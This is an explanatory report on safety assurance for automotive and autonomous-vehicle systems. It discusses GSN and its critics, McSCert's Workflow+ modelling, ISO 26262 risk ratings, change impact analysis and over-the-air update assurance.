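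*Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (2019), which Wassyng wrote with Diskin, Annable and other colleagues, explains why Workflow+, McSCert's alternative to GSN, does not abandon process for product. A regulator can always check whether a company carried out the prescribed steps, even if it is unclear how much safety the steps deliver. Product evidence is more direct, but nobody can reduce a car's safety to a fixed list of measurements, because the car can interact with weather, roads, pedestrians and other drivers in endless ways. The paper therefore adopts a process-based approach that includes checking the product against criteria set in advance.

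### Judging a finished case

A template does not guarantee a good case, so Chowdhury also proposes twelve criteria for evaluating one. Five concern the case's structure. The evaluator checks whether the case follows the rules of its notation, whether links connect each claim to the relevant design documents and evidence, whether a likely change would affect only a small part of the argument, whether readers can find their way around the case, and whether its layout saves or wastes their time. Chowdhury would support a reviewer who refused to evaluate a case too badly presented to understand.

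The seven content criteria are more demanding:

- Convincing basis: the top claim is achievable, the reasoning is explicit and the authors have guarded against confirmation bias. "System X is safe" fails, because it has no stated conditions.
- Rigour: each step has a reason why the sub-claims, if true, make the claim above them true.
- Hazard analysis: the method, the people and the checks on mitigation were good enough.
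- Completeness: the authors justify every use of the word "all".
- Repeated arguments: a standard pattern of argument really fits each place where the authors have used it.
- ALARP: the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a common test in safety law and regulation.
- Confidence: there are grounds for trusting the argument as a whole, and the authors explain any method they used to measure that trust.

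The thesis applies each criterion from the points of view of developers and external reviewers. Developers know the system better and can compare alternative arguments, while external reviewers are less likely to share the developers' assumptions. Chowdhury claims that the criteria make evaluation less subjective, but not objective. The main worked example is an assurance case for a coffee cup, and an appendix has shorter evaluations of two air traffic cases. The coffee cup is a sensible way to explain the method, but it does not show whether reviewers of a real braking system would agree with each other or catch more mistakes.

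### The case against GSN

The templates use GSN, about which Wassyng has mixed feelings. His list of objections in the 2019 slides (ad hoc structure, confirmation bias, false confidence and poor traceability) cites a 2011 paper he wrote with Maibaum, Lawford and Bherer, *Software Certification: Is There a Case Against Safety Cases?* According to Diskin and colleagues, one of its main points was that developers need sufficiently prescriptive guidelines with established foundations. Developers can use GSN to draw an argument, but they still have to decide what the argument should be. Wassyng grants that standard argument patterns help with that decision, but does not think they solve the problem.

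Diskin and colleagues illustrate the objections with an example from the GSN community's own standard. The top claim in the example is that a control system is safe. It rests on two sub-claims, that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and that they built the protection systems to suitable integrity levels. An assumption that the hazard analysis found all the hazards is attached to the reasoning below the claim about identified hazards.

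The assumption is in the wrong place. A claim about identified hazards doesn't need it, because the claim can be true even if the developers missed other hazards. It belongs in the step above, because a system with dangerous hazards that nobody identified is not safe. Moving the assumption up a level or deleting the word "identified" from the claim would fix the mistake. It was in the standard published in 2011 and remained in the second version of 2018.

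The researchers found other problems in the same small diagram. It shows the work on hazards and the work on protection systems as parallel branches, although the probability of a hazard depends on how good the protection system is. It also cites one piece of evidence, a fault tree analysis, for two hazards. If the engineers did the analysis properly for one hazard and badly for the other, the diagram would not show it. Diskin and colleagues say this is because GSN does not record which process produced which data, and this also makes it hard to trace the effects of a design change.

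Their most interesting objection is that many steps in a GSN argument are tautologies. For example, an argument might go from "we found all the hazards" and "we protected the system against each of them" to "the system is safe". If a hazard is by definition anything that could make the system unsafe, the conclusion adds nothing to the premises. The step has content only if it claims that the methods used to find hazards and protect against them reliably produce safe systems. That claim needs support from experience or expert opinion, which GSN does not require. Diskin and colleagues conclude that such cases "fake logical inference" and so create a false sense of confidence.

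This objection also applies to McSCert's own work. Flip-It and the Conjunctive principle produce steps of this type, and the justification has to be added separately. Diskin and colleagues admit that most of the steps in their own Workflow+ version of the example are tautological as pure logic, and that the Workflow+ notation does not fix this by itself. Their remedy is to check separately that the company's safety process conforms to standards and established practice.

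### What can be said for GSN

Wassyng also defends GSN, saying that it is easy to learn and has led many more developers and certifiers to think seriously about what they need to demonstrate. A 2018 survey of practitioners, which Diskin and colleagues summarise, fits both his praise and his criticism. Respondents found graphical safety cases intuitive to read but thought that writing a convincing one took special skill, and they lacked effective ways to manage changes.

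The flawed example is also limited evidence. Diskin and colleagues acknowledge that it was meant to illustrate GSN's symbols, not to be a real safety case. It shows that the notation does not prevent a logical slip and that experts can overlook one for years, but not how often such slips occur in industry or whether engineers using another notation would make fewer.

A defender of GSN could also reply that authors can supply the missing reasons and keep the notation. Chowdhury's criterion of rigour follows this approach and draws on the work of the computer scientist John Rushby. Rushby proposes that each step between claims should be deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above, and that people should judge uncertain evidence only at the bottom of the tree. Software might then be able to check much of the upper part. Chowdhury likes the rigour but warns that a completely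 formal argument may need unrealistic assumptions.

Later proposals have moved in the same direction. Version 3 of the GSN standard, from 2021, added symbols that let authors record challenges to an argument in the diagram. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to justify each step with a side-claim, which states why the sub-claims are sufficient. They also ask authors to search actively for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. These ideas directly address the complaints about tautology and confirmation bias, provided that authors look for doubts they cannot easily dismiss.

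Justifying every step in a GSN tree does not ensure traceability. An author may still not know which steps to revisit when a supplier replaces a sensor. Chowdhury, who still uses GSN, calls it "extremely challenging" to update an assurance case after a design change without redoing all of it.

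## Assuring automated and frequently updated vehicles

Carmakers seldom design a car from scratch. They modify an existing model, and they would like to modify its safety argument too. *Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?*, which Wassyng co-authored with Cassano, Grigorova and others, points out that engineers depend on working in small steps to keep costs down and preserve existing reliability. But the size of a design change is a poor guide to its effect on safety, so the same reasoning can fail when applied to safety assurance. For example, changing a few lines of code in a battery control module could delay the command that closes the contactors, and the car might lose power on a highway.

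### Why automation and updates make this harder

Because a car can interact with its surroundings in endless ways, Diskin and colleagues conclude that any hazard analysis based on a finite number of models and simulations may be incomplete. They don't think better mathematics would solve this, because a proof of safety holds only under certain assumptions, which somebody has to check against the real world by other means.

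All this was already true of a family car in 1990, but it had a driver to handle whatever its designers had not thought of.

According to Diskin and colleagues, people can be confident that a product is acceptably safe only after many copies have run for a long time in varied conditions. A new product has no such record, so it is harder to assure. Engineers have traditionally dealt with this by taking care, innovating in small steps and staying reasonably conservative. The group thinks this is difficult with autonomous driving and wants a method that reconciles conservatism with novelty.

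Carmakers deliver over-the-air updates remotely, without a workshop technician to inspect the car beforehand, see whether the update worked, and reverse it by hand if it did not. In their 2024 slides, Annable and colleagues explain that software now has to do all of this. It must establish which components the car has, their condition, and how the owner has maintained them. It must also check that the car is in a safe state afterwards, because the owner may not know how the updated car should behave. If the update fails, the car has to restore the old version by itself, or the owner could be stuck somewhere dangerous.

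Each update also creates a new variant of the car. If owners can accept or refuse ten independent updates, there could be 1,024 combinations of software on the road, before counting hardware differences. Suppliers may want to update their own components, and the carmaker may not be able to inspect their code.

### Wassyng's questions about autonomy

In 2019 Wassyng asked how much autonomy a task needs, using the example of a robot that does the laundry. A fully autonomous robot might have to sort the clothes and carry loads up and down stairs. If people left sorted clothes in bins beside the washing machine, the robot would have to do neither, and Wassyng asked whether that would be "complete enough". He also asked whether the robot has to use machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing out its rules, and whether machine learning would help.

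Wassyng's two claims, that the requirements are complete and that the implementation meets them, are much harder to support if a car uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians. The car learns from examples, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

For cars, the equivalent of the laundry bins is infrastructure. A traffic light could broadcast its colour, for example, so that no camera had to recognise it. Wassyng expects infrastructure to help with safety but create cybersecurity problems, and he asks what happens when the car has to go where there is none. One answer is that it should not drive itself there. The industry uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated system can drive. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* lists road type, geographic area, time of day, traffic and weather among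 them. A narrower domain leaves fewer situations to analyse but makes the car less useful.

Wassyng says that he is not an expert in robotics, though he believes McSCert's methods apply to it directly.

### A small protective system

Wassyng also suggests keeping a small protective system separate from the complex control system, as at Darlington, where each shutdown system has less than 4% as much code as the control system. In a car, the protective system would have to keep driving the car until it reached a safe place.

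Wassyng and Lawford supervised two master's theses on this problem. In *Safe-AV*, Shah (2019) applied STPA to a self-driving car design that had no safety mechanisms, then added mechanisms to meet the resulting requirements. Shah's design draws on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one becomes unsafe. After a failure, the car is meant to lose abilities gradually and still work well enough to stay safe.

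In *Sentinel*, Deevy (2019) proposed a fault-tolerant architecture for cars at Level 5, the top of SAE's scale of driving automation, where the car never needs a human driver. Deevy, Wassyng and colleagues (2022) later built an assurance case to show that Sentinel is at least as safe as other architectures for autonomous vehicles. But they were arguing for their own design, so Wassyng's warning about confirmation bias applies to them too.

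A more recent McMaster thesis shows how hard it is to apply Darlington's approach to cars. Faron (2026), in *Safety Enhancement of AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicle Architectures via Assurance Case Design Analysis*, started from a student-competition vehicle design that used AI to perceive the car's surroundings. Faron proposed a parallel layer that processes the same sensor data with conventional, deterministic algorithms and overrides the car's commands when the two layers disagree. A reactor's shutdown system can monitor a limited set of physical quantities, but Faron's layer has to work out what is on the road, which is much of what makes driving hard to automate. Because both layers use the same sensors, a dirty camera could mislead both.

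### Rating hazards without a driver

Removing the driver also affects the ratings under ISO 26262. In their 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles, Annable and colleagues note that early automated features can rely on a human to take over, but Level 5 cars cannot, so they will have to be much safer.

In the battery example, unintended deceleration on a highway got ASIL C, with controllability rated C2. If the car were driving itself and nobody on board were ready to steer it onto the shoulder, controllability could worsen to C3. The three ratings would then add up to ten instead of nine, and the event would get ASIL D. This is an illustration, not a result from McSCert. The rating might well stay at C2, because controllability includes what other road users can do, and the driver behind can still brake.

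If teams rated every hazardous event in a driverless car C3, the ASIL would depend only on severity and exposure. Every event with the highest severity would then get at least ASIL A, unless the team rated its exposure as zero.

A person in the car who is not driving may not be much help either. In Level 3 automation, the car drives itself but a human has to take over when the system fails. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, criticised the assumption behind this arrangement, citing research showing that people make poor safety drivers. A team that gives a Level 3 car C2 because somebody is behind the wheel should therefore have evidence that this person can react in time.

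Even perfect ratings would leave a gap, because ISO 26262 does not cover a car that hits somebody while everything works as designed. Four newer documents cover parts of this gap, and all of them were available to carmakers by 2026:

- ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *The Safety of Autonomy* describes its purpose as showing that nominal behaviour is safe. For example, a camera that works properly may still fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun.
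- UL 4600, which first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address.
- ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles.
- ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems.

The last two are not full international standards. A carmaker that uses all four alongside ISO 26262 has a lot of overlapping guidance to reconcile. Diskin and colleagues had already noticed in 2019 that the documents a manufacturer must follow often overlap and can contradict each other. They proposed merging the documents into one model, but someone would have to spell out how they all relate, and managing the result would require software.

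### How Workflow+ works

Workflow+, which McSCert developed with General Motors, is meant to hold the safety process, its data and the resulting argument in one model. Experts start with a metamodel, which sets out the steps engineers must take, the data each step uses and produces, and the rules the data must meet. When engineers follow the metamodel for a particular system, they record what they did in an instance of it.

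The 2020 paper uses risk assessment under ISO 26262 as its example. The metamodel has four steps. In the first three, engineers rate severity, controllability and exposure, and each rating gets a review. In the fourth, software looks up the ASIL. For the battery example, the instance would contain the hazardous event, its three ratings, their reviews, and ASIL C.

The GSN tree for the same task left out the risk of misreading the table. In Workflow+, the look-up is a separate step and needs its own claim that it works correctly. Engineers certify the look-up software once and do not have to review every ASIL it produces.

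A metamodel's rules are called constraints. Syntactic constraints concern the form of the data, such as the rule that every hazardous event must have exactly one severity rating. Software can check these. Semantic constraints concern whether the data is right, which usually takes human judgement. Workflow+ therefore gives each rating a field called "Valid?", which reviewers set to true or false. If the field is false or empty, the instance violates the constraint.

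McSCert builds the safety argument from these constraints. If a severity rating exists and has passed its review, Workflow+ supports the claim "Severity is correct". Such claims combine into broader ones, up to the claim that the system is safe. If every step is sound, any instance that meets the original constraints also satisfies the top claim. Engineers can therefore build the argument once, in the metamodel, and reuse it for each system that follows the plan.

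The name "Severity is correct" overstates that claim, because the software can confirm only that somebody entered a rating and a reviewer approved it. Diskin and colleagues acknowledge that validity is the most difficult thing to check, so they set review criteria that are hard to pass.

They consider a system acceptably safe if it passes two conformance checks. One compares the execution with the plan, to see whether the engineers did everything the metamodel requires. The other compares the plan with a model of the relevant standards, regulations, company procedures and expert knowledge.

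A company could follow a worthless plan perfectly, so it is important to check the plan against the standards. This check was the less developed one, as the group had no formal definition in 2019 of what it means for a plan to conform to a standard and left that to future work. The group also accepts that the standards themselves must be justified by experience and empirical evidence.

### Tracing one change

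A change impact analysis identifies which parts of a design and its safety argument a change affects. In GSN, an engineer can follow the lines between claims, but the 2020 paper notes that these lines do not show effects on parts of the tree that nobody connected. Workflow+ also records which data each step used and produced, so software can trace the change through the engineering work itself.

Suppose the maker of the plug-in hybrid sends out an update that lets the car drive itself on highways. In this hypothetical case, the analysis could go as follows:

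1. The engineers change the item definition, because the driver no longer has to pay attention.
2. The controllability rating depends on the driver, so the software flags the C2 rating and its review.
3. The engineers rate controllability again. If they choose C3, the automatic look-up changes the ASIL from C to D.
4. The safety goal has the same ASIL as the event, so the software flags the goal and the requirements that come from it, including the time limit for closing the contactors.
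5. The engineers check whether their design and test evidence for those requirements is strong enough for ASIL D.

If the engineers decide in step 3 that other drivers can still avoid a collision, they keep C2 and nothing further along this path has to change.

The analysis can produce false negatives and false positives. A false negative is something that the change affects but the software does not flag. This would happen here if nobody had recorded that the C2 rating assumed an attentive driver. The software would have no link to follow, and the car would keep an ASIL that no longer fitted it. A false positive is something the software flags unnecessarily. Software that flagged everything would never miss an effect, but it would be useless. Flagging the severity rating here would be a false positive. It belongs to the same hazardous event, but it needs no review because the collision would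 be just as bad whoever was driving.

Annable and colleagues expect detailed links to reduce both kinds of error. The 2020 metamodel shows how this could work, because it attaches exposure to the driving situation instead of to each hazardous event. If people start driving on highways more often, the software should flag every hazardous event linked to highway driving. If only one event's controllability changes, the software doesn't need to flag the others.

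However, someone has to create all these links. The 2020 paper describes the modelling effort as "substantial", but says that companies do most of it once and reuse the results many times. That is plausible for the metamodel, but engineers still have to fill in an instance for every system, and any link they forget could cause a false negative.

### What the Workflow+ papers report

Most of the published evidence on Workflow+ comes from the people developing it. When Diskin and colleagues described the method in 2019, they had not started building a tool. In a conference tutorial a year later, *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, Annable, Askarpour and colleagues said they had used it to analyse safety-critical components of autonomous vehicles. Their industrial partners reported that Workflow+ could bring order to ad hoc safety processes and made changes easier to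 trace. This feedback is encouraging, but it is second-hand and comes from partners in the project.

The 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles compares Workflow+ with GSN using the ASIL example. The comparison makes a good case that Workflow+ records more of the relationships in the data. Because it is an argument about the two notations and not an experiment with engineers, it cannot show that engineers who use Workflow+ make fewer mistakes.

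The next papers were more practical. In a master's thesis, Chiang (2021) developed an editor for Workflow+ and claimed only that it could "partially address" some of the difficulties carmakers face. Annable, Chiang and colleagues (2022) explained how to generate assurance cases from the models and discussed an initial evaluation of the method in practice. Annable and colleagues (2023) described what they learned from building a tool on Eclipse, a widely used software development platform.

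Carmakers often struggle to understand how a change affects a vehicle they have already assured. In a 2024 conference paper, Annable and colleagues address this problem by demonstrating how the links in Workflow+ can support a change impact analysis of advanced automotive systems. A demonstration is a reasonable step for a new method. A carmaker could measure how often the analysis misses something by running it on past design changes whose effects are already known.

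### Over-the-air updates and unfinished work

McSCert's work on over-the-air updates began with assurance case templates. Chowdhury created a partial template that complies with ISO 26262 and the cybersecurity guidebook SAE J3061, and used a version of it in a case study to find and mitigate possible weaknesses in update systems. Combining the two documents makes sense because an attacker who sends a car a fake update can make it unsafe without any component failing. In 2021, the year of Chowdhury's thesis, ISO and SAE published a full cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a carmaker would now need to adapt the template.

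By 2024 the group wanted to use Workflow+ for updates. "We are not quite there yet," Annable and colleagues wrote in their slides that May, and they listed what they still had to add:

- Support for product families. The software needs to track which parts of the process and argument several variants share, so that a change to a shared part flags every variant it affects.
- Ways to package data. Impact analysis needs data in small pieces, but engineers also need complete work products, and they need to know which physical component and which supplier each piece belongs to.
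- Partly automatic argument generation. The group thought frequent updates would make this almost unavoidable, but engineers could still build metamodels in too many different ways for software to do much of the work.

The slides also show a more basic gap in Workflow+. It could produce an argument for each activity, such as a hazard analysis, but had no specific approach for combining these into an argument that the whole car is safe. The group was considering the Overarching Properties, which Michael Holloway described in a 2019 NASA report. These are intent (the specification describes what people need), correctness (the system meets the specification) and innocuity (anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm). Intent and correctness closely resemble Wassyng's two claims. Innocuity would be a useful addition for a car that receives frequent updates, since new software may add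 functions that nobody requested.

The group has since worked on how much detail an argument should contain. Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, say that people tend to include unnecessary details of the system, which makes arguments harder to understand and reuse. To avoid this, the 2024 slides suggest that engineers make one claim that they have dealt with every hazard, and leave the details of each hazard in the evidence. When an update adds a hazard, they have to add evidence but may not have to rewrite the argument. However, the claim looks the same whether the team found five hazards or fifty, so a reviewer has to follow the links to judge it.

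Other researchers are also trying to keep assurance cases up to date. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, point out that a claim can become invalid because a component has degraded, even if nobody has changed the design. The impact analysis in the 2024 Workflow+ slides starts from a known change, so to catch a gradually degrading camera, a carmaker would also need to monitor its cars on the road and feed the results back into the assurance case.
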